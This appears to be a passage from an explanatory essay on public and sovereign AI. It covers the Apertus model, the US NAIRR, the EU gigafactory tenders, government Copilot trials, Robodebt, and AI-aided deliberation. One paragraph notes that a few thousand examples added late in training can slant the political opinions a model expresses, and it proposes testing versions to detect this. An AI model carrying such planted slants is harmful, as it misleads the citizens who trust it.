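The training run used fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which Europe's AI Act presumes systemic risk. If each chip performed 300 trillion useful operations a second, the run took about 5.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, it would have cost around $15 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the smaller version. This is a rough estimate, but the true figure is very unlikely to be in the billions.

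People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, knows of at least 70 deployments outside the team and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller version for the work. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles confidential personal documents in many languages.

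Apertus is much weaker at other tasks. In the team's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city and found the answers more useful than before, but less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client.

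Some of the gap is due to openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data, which makes their models worse. Teo's group chose Apertus anyway because its researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model. A researcher studying bias might make the same choice, but a bank that wanted a programming assistant probably wouldn't.

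Spain and Italy have also used public supercomputers to train models in their own languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates Spain's ALIA project, which Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced in January 2025. Its open models cover Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, and the largest has 40 billion parameters. The centre trained them on MareNostrum 5, which cost roughly €200 million and also supports many other kinds of research. In Italy, Sapienza University of Rome used the public Leonardo supercomputer to train Minerva, a model with about 7 billion parameters, largely on Italian text. Both countries' models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

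### Computing for American researchers

The United States has concentrated on giving researchers access to computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. Researchers can apply through it for time on federal supercomputers, and for computing credits and models from private partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects.

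In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) made the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent and chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run it. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that the award for the operations centre is $35 million over five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had described a plan to spend $35 million every year. The money pays for coordination, training and an application website for researchers, but the chips have to come from elsewhere. In 2023, a federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the whole resource.

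An accountable agency runs NAIRR for a public purpose, but the service depends partly on donations. A company that donates computing can stop, and a researcher who wants to expose a flaw in OpenAI's models might prefer not to need OpenAI's help. The service also isn't fully secure in law, and for now it depends mainly on NSF's decision to continue it. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally, according to MeriTalk.

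### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union depends on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products and services, according to its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Officials who want *AI sovereignty* want to be able to build and run AI without a foreign company's or government's permission. Their largest project is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres for training and running advanced models. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

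The plan's headline figure is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public money. Each smaller site could receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and each larger site could receive twice as much. The EU's total for all seven sites would be up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and national governments are to match both sums. Only the first €1 billion is a firm EU commitment, because the rest depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028.

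Private companies would own the sites. The EU and national governments would pay by promising to buy computing time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases from a site can't exceed 17% of the cost of its computing equipment. If governments only match that, public buyers would cover about a third of the cost. They would have guaranteed time on the machines, but the companies would decide most of what the sites do.

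Companies have been slower to commit than the Commission hoped. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, but the formal call had received no bids by October 22, 2026, three weeks before its original deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That alone means little, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is a clearer sign of reluctance. It lost enthusiasm during the long tender process and is building a data centre near Berlin without waiting for a subsidy, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*.

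Bidding for the three larger sites closed on December 3. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the other four until February 4, 2027, so that governments have time to approve their share. Nokia, Telia and three other companies have teamed up to bid and plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Each site must open within 18 months of signing its contract, so the first may not be running until well into 2028.

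### One company's commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, far more than any of these projects. The table compares the amounts, converting euros at the rate DW (2026) used for the European plan (€30 billion to $34 billion).

| Project | Amount | In dollars | Period | Share of $895 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion | $34 billion | Two phases, the second after 2027 | 3.8% |
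| Gigafactories, public money | €10 billion | $11.3 billion | Two phases, the second after 2027 | 1.3% |
| Gigafactories, firm EU money | €1 billion | $1.1 billion | To the end of 2027 | 0.13% |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | $35 million | Five years | 0.004% |
| Training Apertus's larger version (rough estimate) | $15 million | $15 million | A few months | 0.002% |

Annual figures give a fairer comparison because the periods differ. If Anthropic spread its commitments evenly over ten years and the Europeans spread theirs over seven, Anthropic would spend about $90 billion a year, roughly 18 times the $5 billion or so that the Europeans would spend on all seven gigafactories together.

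But the comparison makes public AI look weaker than it is. A company with many millions of users needs most of its computing to answer them, while a public developer could train a model and let others run it. A single gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as those in the Apertus estimate could repeat that training run in about 58 hours. Europe's public developers could train models many times larger than Apertus if the sites open, they get enough time on the machines, and they can hire the researchers.

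### How good does a public model have to be?

Current public budgets are far too small to match the frontier. Public money can create a strong competitor, but it can take decades. France and West Germany backed the creation of Airbus in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because airliners change slowly. AI models change faster, and a government seems unlikely to wait 33 years for a good one.

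A fallback can be much less capable than the model it replaces, as long as it does the necessary work acceptably when a supplier raises its price, goes bankrupt or cuts off service after a letter from the US government. Apertus is probably good enough for Ticino's translations, but it wouldn't be for a hospital that had come to rely on a frontier model for difficult diagnoses. A fallback also works only if someone has installed it and trained staff to use it beforehand, since 18 days without a model is too little time to start from nothing.

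A ministry can already download an open-weight model from Meta or Alibaba and keep it, and many of these models are better than Apertus. With Apertus, the ministry also knows how the developers trained the model, and a public institution has a reason to keep releasing new versions. Alibaba might stop publishing its best models whenever that suited its business, and old copies would slowly become less useful.

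A public model could also keep private prices down if customers could realistically switch to it. Apertus may do this a little for translation, but it has no such effect on the price of programming assistants. Open-weight models already put much more pressure on prices. A public alternative would matter more if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, or if governments barred Chinese ones.

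The case for a fallback is therefore stronger than the case for a public frontier model, at least at present prices. A country that wanted reliable translation, record-keeping and benefits advice might get more for its money from good small models and the staff to run them than from a share of 100,000 chips.

### The pope's question and Fortunato's trilemma

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter on church teaching, that deals partly with AI. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato takes from it the question of who holds power over the technology on which collective life increasingly depends, and how they use it. The encyclical contains no plan for regulation, but Fortunato values it for raising this question because most debates about AI policy concern productivity, jobs and competitiveness rather than who controls the technology.

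Fortunato also describes a *trilemma*, three goals a country may have that seem impossible to achieve together: AI that is accountable to its citizens, public control of the infrastructure behind it, and technology that can compete with the best. He thinks no major power has achieved all three.

The United States has the most competitive technology. Fortunato describes its government and companies as captives of each other, since the government needs the companies to keep the country's lead and the companies need government subsidies and protection. The June order against Anthropic suggests that he understates the government's power, though citizens had almost no way to judge how the government used it.

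China fits the trilemma better, though imperfectly. Its government directs strategic technology, its companies are competitive, and its citizens can't vote out anyone involved. But Chinese models still trail American ones by some months, and companies such as Alibaba have their own customers and ambitions, so the state and its companies are less fully merged than Fortunato suggests.

Europe is an awkward case for Fortunato's trilemma. It has elected governments and the most ambitious AI law, but it controls little of the technology and has few companies near the frontier. In a true trilemma, giving up one goal should make the other two possible. In a well-known example from economics, a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders and control of its own interest rates. It can't have all three, because investors would move their money until one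 gave way. Europe seems to have only one of Fortunato's three goals, and he identifies no comparable mechanism that would keep it from the others.

Mathias Risse of Harvard has a similar scheme in which the United States, China and the EU each meet at most two of three conditions. But Risse counts governance and a commitment to rights separately from technological power, so the EU can meet two. The number of goals a country reaches depends a good deal on who chooses the goals.

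The trilemma therefore works better as a description of three governments in 2026 than as a general law, since the American space programme of the 1960s met all three goals. Fortunato regards the concentration of AI as a political choice, so he presumably thinks better choices could bring the goals closer together. The gigafactories are only a weak test of this, because Europe has chosen to rent the machines from private owners.

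He also points out that the American arrangement would break down if models became cheap and ordinary, since the government's partners would lose their value. Public AI would benefit from the same change, because a model two years behind the best would be good enough for far more people.

### Who profits from sovereignty?

Much of the money for AI sovereignty would go to the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, 100,000 advanced chips would cost $3 billion, more than half the price of a €5 billion gigafactory. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the announcement on CDE Almería. The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon, become a site's main early customers. Open Future warns that the services these companies sell from the site may fall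 outside the sovereignty conditions.

Still, buying a chip creates less dependence than renting a model. Nvidia can't use a chip it has sold to read a ministry's documents or change how the ministry's model answers. The American government could block the sale of replacements, but the existing machines would keep running for years. This is a good reason for public bodies to own some computers, but the EU's plan only gives them time on computers that others own.

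Talk of sovereignty can also be race framing in a new form. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) describes the gigafactories as a bid to "catch up", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has told governments that every country needs its own AI, which would increase demand for the chips his company sells. Ticino's migration office would still have documents to translate if the United States and China were no longer rivals, but a plan to keep up with them would lose much of its purpose. The gigafactories fall between these two cases. European companies and researchers do need computing, but nobody knows whether they need this much of it in this form. Building at this scale before the demand exists will also push European developers toward AI that needs huge data centres.

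A government that pays for an AI model may want to decide what it tells people, a danger that mostly doesn't arise with private AI. China already does this openly through its rules for chatbots. An elected government could do it more subtly, by asking for a schools model that describes the government's record generously or by giving the contract to a developer who would know what was expected. Because people tend to trust a library more than an advertisement, a slanted public model might persuade more of them than a slanted private one.

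Apertus has some protection against this because universities run it, not a ministry, and anyone can examine the code and compare versions. But no person could read all 15 trillion tokens of its training data, and a few thousand well-chosen examples added late in training can change the opinions a model expresses. Outsiders would do better to test its answers. A newspaper could put the same hundred political questions to every new version and print the ones whose answers had changed since the last election.

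## AI used by governments and citizens

A public model with no political slant could still help an agency treat people badly, because an agency that works faster can also make mistakes faster. There is decent evidence that AI helps officials get through some of their work, but much less that it helps citizens influence officials or correct officials' mistakes.

### What trials in government offices found

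Many public sector workers started using AI before their employers adopted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries, 74% of whom had used AI at work. In the seven EU countries, 65% had used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Most used it for emails and documents, and few used it to deal directly with the public. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

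The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 staff in a three-month trial in late 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users answered a survey and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The researchers calculated the average from the midpoint of the range of minutes each user chose, and did not time anyone's work.

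The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is more convincing because it compares 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for differences in their jobs and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have been keener or quicker in ways the adjustment missed. The trial also left out the jobcentre staff who deal with claimants.

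Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials and estimated that the government's generative AI saved 1.83 hours a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). That is about 22 minutes a day, close to the British figures. British government programmers who used AI coding assistants reported saving more, 56 minutes a day, but they may have been too optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

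Estimates of the time AI saves fall when researchers also count the work it adds. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 officials kept diaries of what they used Copilot for and estimated how long each task would have taken without it. The researchers counted a task as lost time if the official threw away the result or did the task only because Copilot was available.

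| Task | Average hours saved, before adjustment | Average hours saved, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Researchers also watched 11 officials at work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time, but they were slower and worse at a spreadsheet task. The sample is too small to show much. In the diaries, 22% of officials said Copilot had presented false information as fact and 43% said it hadn't, though some of the 43% may not have noticed.

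Some officials used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made it more productive, but it had not examined this closely.

The Central Bank of Ireland ran the most rigorous of these trials, described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The 143 staff who took part worked on either insurers' reports or a large dataset, and researchers chose at random who could use AI. The markers didn't know who had used it. On the reports, AI users scored 17% higher and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50, and staff who had done poorly on an earlier test gained the most. On the dataset, AI users scored 12% lower and saved no significant time.

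The Irish trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better on the same data. An agency would still need to test AI on its own work, since skill at summarising reports is weak evidence of skill at judging benefit claims.

None of these trials measured whether the public got better decisions. A mistaken government bill is harder to correct than a bad summary, because the person billed has to prove the mistake, while an official can throw the summary away.

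### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had claimed too much in welfare, though it involved nothing that most people would now call AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only their annual income. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

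Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year would give A$1,000 a fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so she would seem to have lied about her earnings. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. From 2017 a tribunal ruled against some of the debts, but the government did not appeal and kept making similar demands on other people. It gave up in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a public legal aid service. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

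In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications officials should check. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checking an application often couldn't see why the model had rated it high-risk.

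But people caused much of the harm without software. Under a harsh reading of the law, a parent who had not paid a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

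Two reporters, one from a newspaper and one from television, did much to expose the scandal, along with two persistent members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

In both countries, automation helped officials repeat a mistake on a large scale, and each victim's case at first seemed to be an individual problem. People outside the agencies took years to correct it. Better AI might have spotted the error in the Australian arithmetic, but the government's lawyers had also spotted it. AI might have been more useful to the people who received the demands, because they could have asked it to explain the calculation and draft an appeal.

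### How AI-aided deliberation works

Governments also ask citizens for their views, and AI is making the answers harder to interpret. In 2017, according to Schneier on Security, broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments to be sent to the American telecoms regulator, and a 19-year-old student sent in millions on the other side. That took only simple software. By one 2025 estimate, people were using AI to help write a fifth of the comments sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes campaigners who use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures.

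Some AI-written letters to officials help people who have a real grievance but not the time or expertise to write it up. But an official who receives a million thoughtful letters can no longer tell how many people care. *AI-aided deliberation* avoids that problem by starting with a known group of people, then using AI to look for statements that most of them can accept.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known system in the journal *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that political decisions become legitimate through free and reasoned discussion. It works as follows:

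1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce a revised statement, and the members say whether they prefer it.

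Across the experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer and fairer. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the exercise with an online assembly of about 200 people who matched the British population.

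The mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers paid to mediate, so the AI might not beat a professional. Participants never spoke to one another. Nobody checked their facts, so a group that started with the same false belief could have reached a clear, fair and widely supported statement of it.

In a larger exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the surrounding county, about a tenth of its adults, suggested ideas for its future and voted on other people's. Google's AI tools summarised the results. This shows that AI can help a local government make sense of about a million votes. It provides less evidence about deliberation, because residents mostly clicked to agree or disagree, and participants were self-selected.

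People may also be less willing to join a discussion if AI runs it. In an experiment with 1,850 Germans, published by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch in 2025, people who read about deliberation with AI were less interested in taking part and expected a worse discussion than people who read about the same tasks with human facilitators. Participants had only read a description, and might have changed their minds after taking part.

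### Does anyone have to act on the result?

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in connecting online consultations to government. In 2015 volunteers and officials used a website called vTaiwan to ask what to do about Uber, the ride-hailing company. The site ran on Polis, software that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. People can add their own statements but can't reply to others, so they have little reason to post insults. Polis then groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group.

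Participants first split into supporters of Uber and supporters of the taxi drivers, but both groups wanted safe cars, insured passengers and fair competition. The government drew on these points in the rules it adopted the next year. By a common count, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues by 2018, and about 80% had led to some government action. An issue usually went ahead only if a ministry was willing to take part, which makes that rate less impressive.

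In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, used a more representative method. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and picked 447 of those who replied to reflect the population. They discussed scams and false information in online groups of about ten, and AI helped summarise what they said. Most wanted platforms to verify who was paying for adverts. The legislature passed a law along those lines in July, though it would probably have done so anyway, since scam adverts with fake celebrities were already infuriating people.

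Neither consultation was binding. Ireland linked a consultation more closely to a decision, without using AI. In 2017, 99 randomly selected citizens recommended legalising abortion. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something similar for the rules of an AI model. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it compare its answers with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, used Polis to suggest and vote on principles. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

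About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including race and disability.

The public had no power over the models Anthropic sold. Anthropic's researchers also had considerable influence over the public's version of the constitution, because they removed statements they considered hateful or irrelevant, merged similar ones, and turned the rest into principles. The main lasting change Anthropic announced was a principle about respecting disability rights, which it added to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

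The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model, but Anthropic was free to ignore those rules. Companies and governments could also ignore the recommendations of Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly on the pace of AI, unless a law required them at least to respond in public.

### The narrow corridor

An AI system that helps officials find tax cheats makes the state more powerful, but a consultation that officials can ignore gives citizens little added power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why this difference matters in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), arguing that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A state that is too weak cannot protect people from feuds, warlords or oppressive customs, and one too strong for society to restrain becomes despotic. A country stays in the narrow corridor between these outcomes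 only if state and society keep growing stronger together.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025) apply this idea to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They think artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control people so closely that they could no longer resist, or companies and other private groups could become so capable that the government lost its authority and could barely enforce its laws. They don't want governments to avoid AI, since an agency that can't keep up with the companies it regulates is also dangerous.

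Bullock and his co-authors also consider discretion inside agencies. A caseworker who meets a claimant has some discretion and may notice when the rules produce an absurd result. If software makes the decision, much of that discretion moves to the people who design the system, who may never meet a claimant. Robodebt shifted discretion in this way using simple arithmetic. Officials had previously done more to check a person's earnings before demanding money, and the scheme left that checking to the person.

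AI can make an agency more accurate and still leave citizens with less protection. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 5% of them wrong, and a tribunal can hear 500 appeals a month. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, all 500 get a hearing. If AI then lets the agency make 50,000 decisions a month and get only 2% wrong, 1,000 people receive wrong decisions. The tribunal can still hear only 500 appeals, so the other 500 people have no remedy.

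In this hypothetical case, far more people get a correct decision than before, so the agency shouldn't necessarily go back to its old methods. It could pay for a bigger tribunal, or the tribunal could use AI too. But an agency usually has its own reasons to pay for faster decisions and few to pay for faster appeals against them.

The corridor is a useful picture but an imprecise theory. Nobody has a good measure of a society's strength, so after a democracy collapses it is easy to say that society must have been too weak. Governments also can't use the theory to work out how much AI is too much.

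### What makes a society strong

A few hundred strangers who discuss a question for a weekend may reach a wise conclusion, but they then disband. If the government ignores them, they can't call a strike, sue or campaign against it at the next election. A union, party or church can, because its members have learned to work together and expect to need one another again. The philosopher John Dewey called such a group a *public*, meaning people who recognise that they share a problem and organise to do something about it.

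*Voices in the Code* (2022), by David Robinson, describes how doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over an algorithm that would influence who received a donated kidney in the United States. Patients and donors' families joined in, and all of them argued about fairness for roughly a decade. Few got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result. The patients might have had less reason to accept a compromise that a language model had drafted in seconds.

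Lasting groups can also survive disagreements that would break up a temporary one. In Minnesota, the coalition ISAIAH includes churches, Islamic centres, Black barbershops and about 500 childcare centres. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others were pleased. The coalition held together because its leaders already met regularly and had practice bargaining with one another. The next year it helped get a large package of social programmes through a state senate where its allies had a one-seat majority.

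AI could strengthen groups like these by taking minutes, translating at meetings or finding points on which members agree. It could also let politicians do without them. A candidate who can send every voter a personal message needs a local organisation less, and the voters who receive those messages have no connection with each other through which to organise if the candidate breaks a promise. Researchers have done little work on which effect is larger, partly because they have paid more attention to temporary assemblies.

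Organised groups are not always good for democracy. Clubs and associations helped the Nazis gain support in the 1920s and early 1930s. Such groups also leave out people with no time for meetings. An assembly chosen by random draw can include those people, and lasting groups can press the government to respond to it. The two would probably work better together than either would alone.

### Two futures, and how to tell them apart

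Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people to support his hopeful scenario, in which citizens use AI to check on politicians. Participants who used AI to investigate political questions became better informed and better at spotting false claims. This supports his scenario only modestly, because those who used an ordinary internet search gained about as much.

Page's other example is from Brazil, where activists launched software called Rosie in 2016 to find and publish suspicious items in legislators' expenses. Rosie did work that would have taken people a very long time, but it could only report a suspicious expense, such as a lunch. People had to decide whether to make the legislator pay the money back.

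The hopeful scenario also requires AI agents that serve their users. Page thinks competition and openness would have to keep AI companies from slanting the agents' answers. Timcke (2025) is less hopeful in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* because he considers the concentrated ownership of AI a more basic threat to democracy than false information.

In Page's dark scenario, AI could give every person a watcher. East Germany's Stasi had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI makes repression as cheap and precise as people assume, and argue that it has inherent weaknesses. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide what they think, so a government's AI would learn mostly from what they pretend to believe.

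In both scenarios, officials and citizens can save time by using AI at first, so surveys of time saved can't show which one is happening. A more useful measure would be how long an agency takes to find and correct a mistake that affects many people. Robodebt, for example, ran for about four years. If agencies that used AI typically found such mistakes within weeks and repaid people without a lawsuit, that would be good evidence for the hopeful scenario.

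It would also help to know whether the public can use models about as good as the government's, and whether officials can read people's conversations with those models. A citizen who uses an AI agent to check a minister's claims gains little if the police receive a copy of the conversation. For consultations, the most useful figure would be how often they led a government to do something it hadn't already wanted to do.

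An agency could test whether AI helps people challenge its mistakes. It could offer an AI adviser, run by an independent body, to a randomly chosen half of the people whose claims it rejected, and compare how many in each half appealed and how many won. If more people with the adviser won, AI would have helped them correct mistakes that would otherwise have stood. If they appealed more often but waited two years for a hearing, the agency would know it needed more judges.
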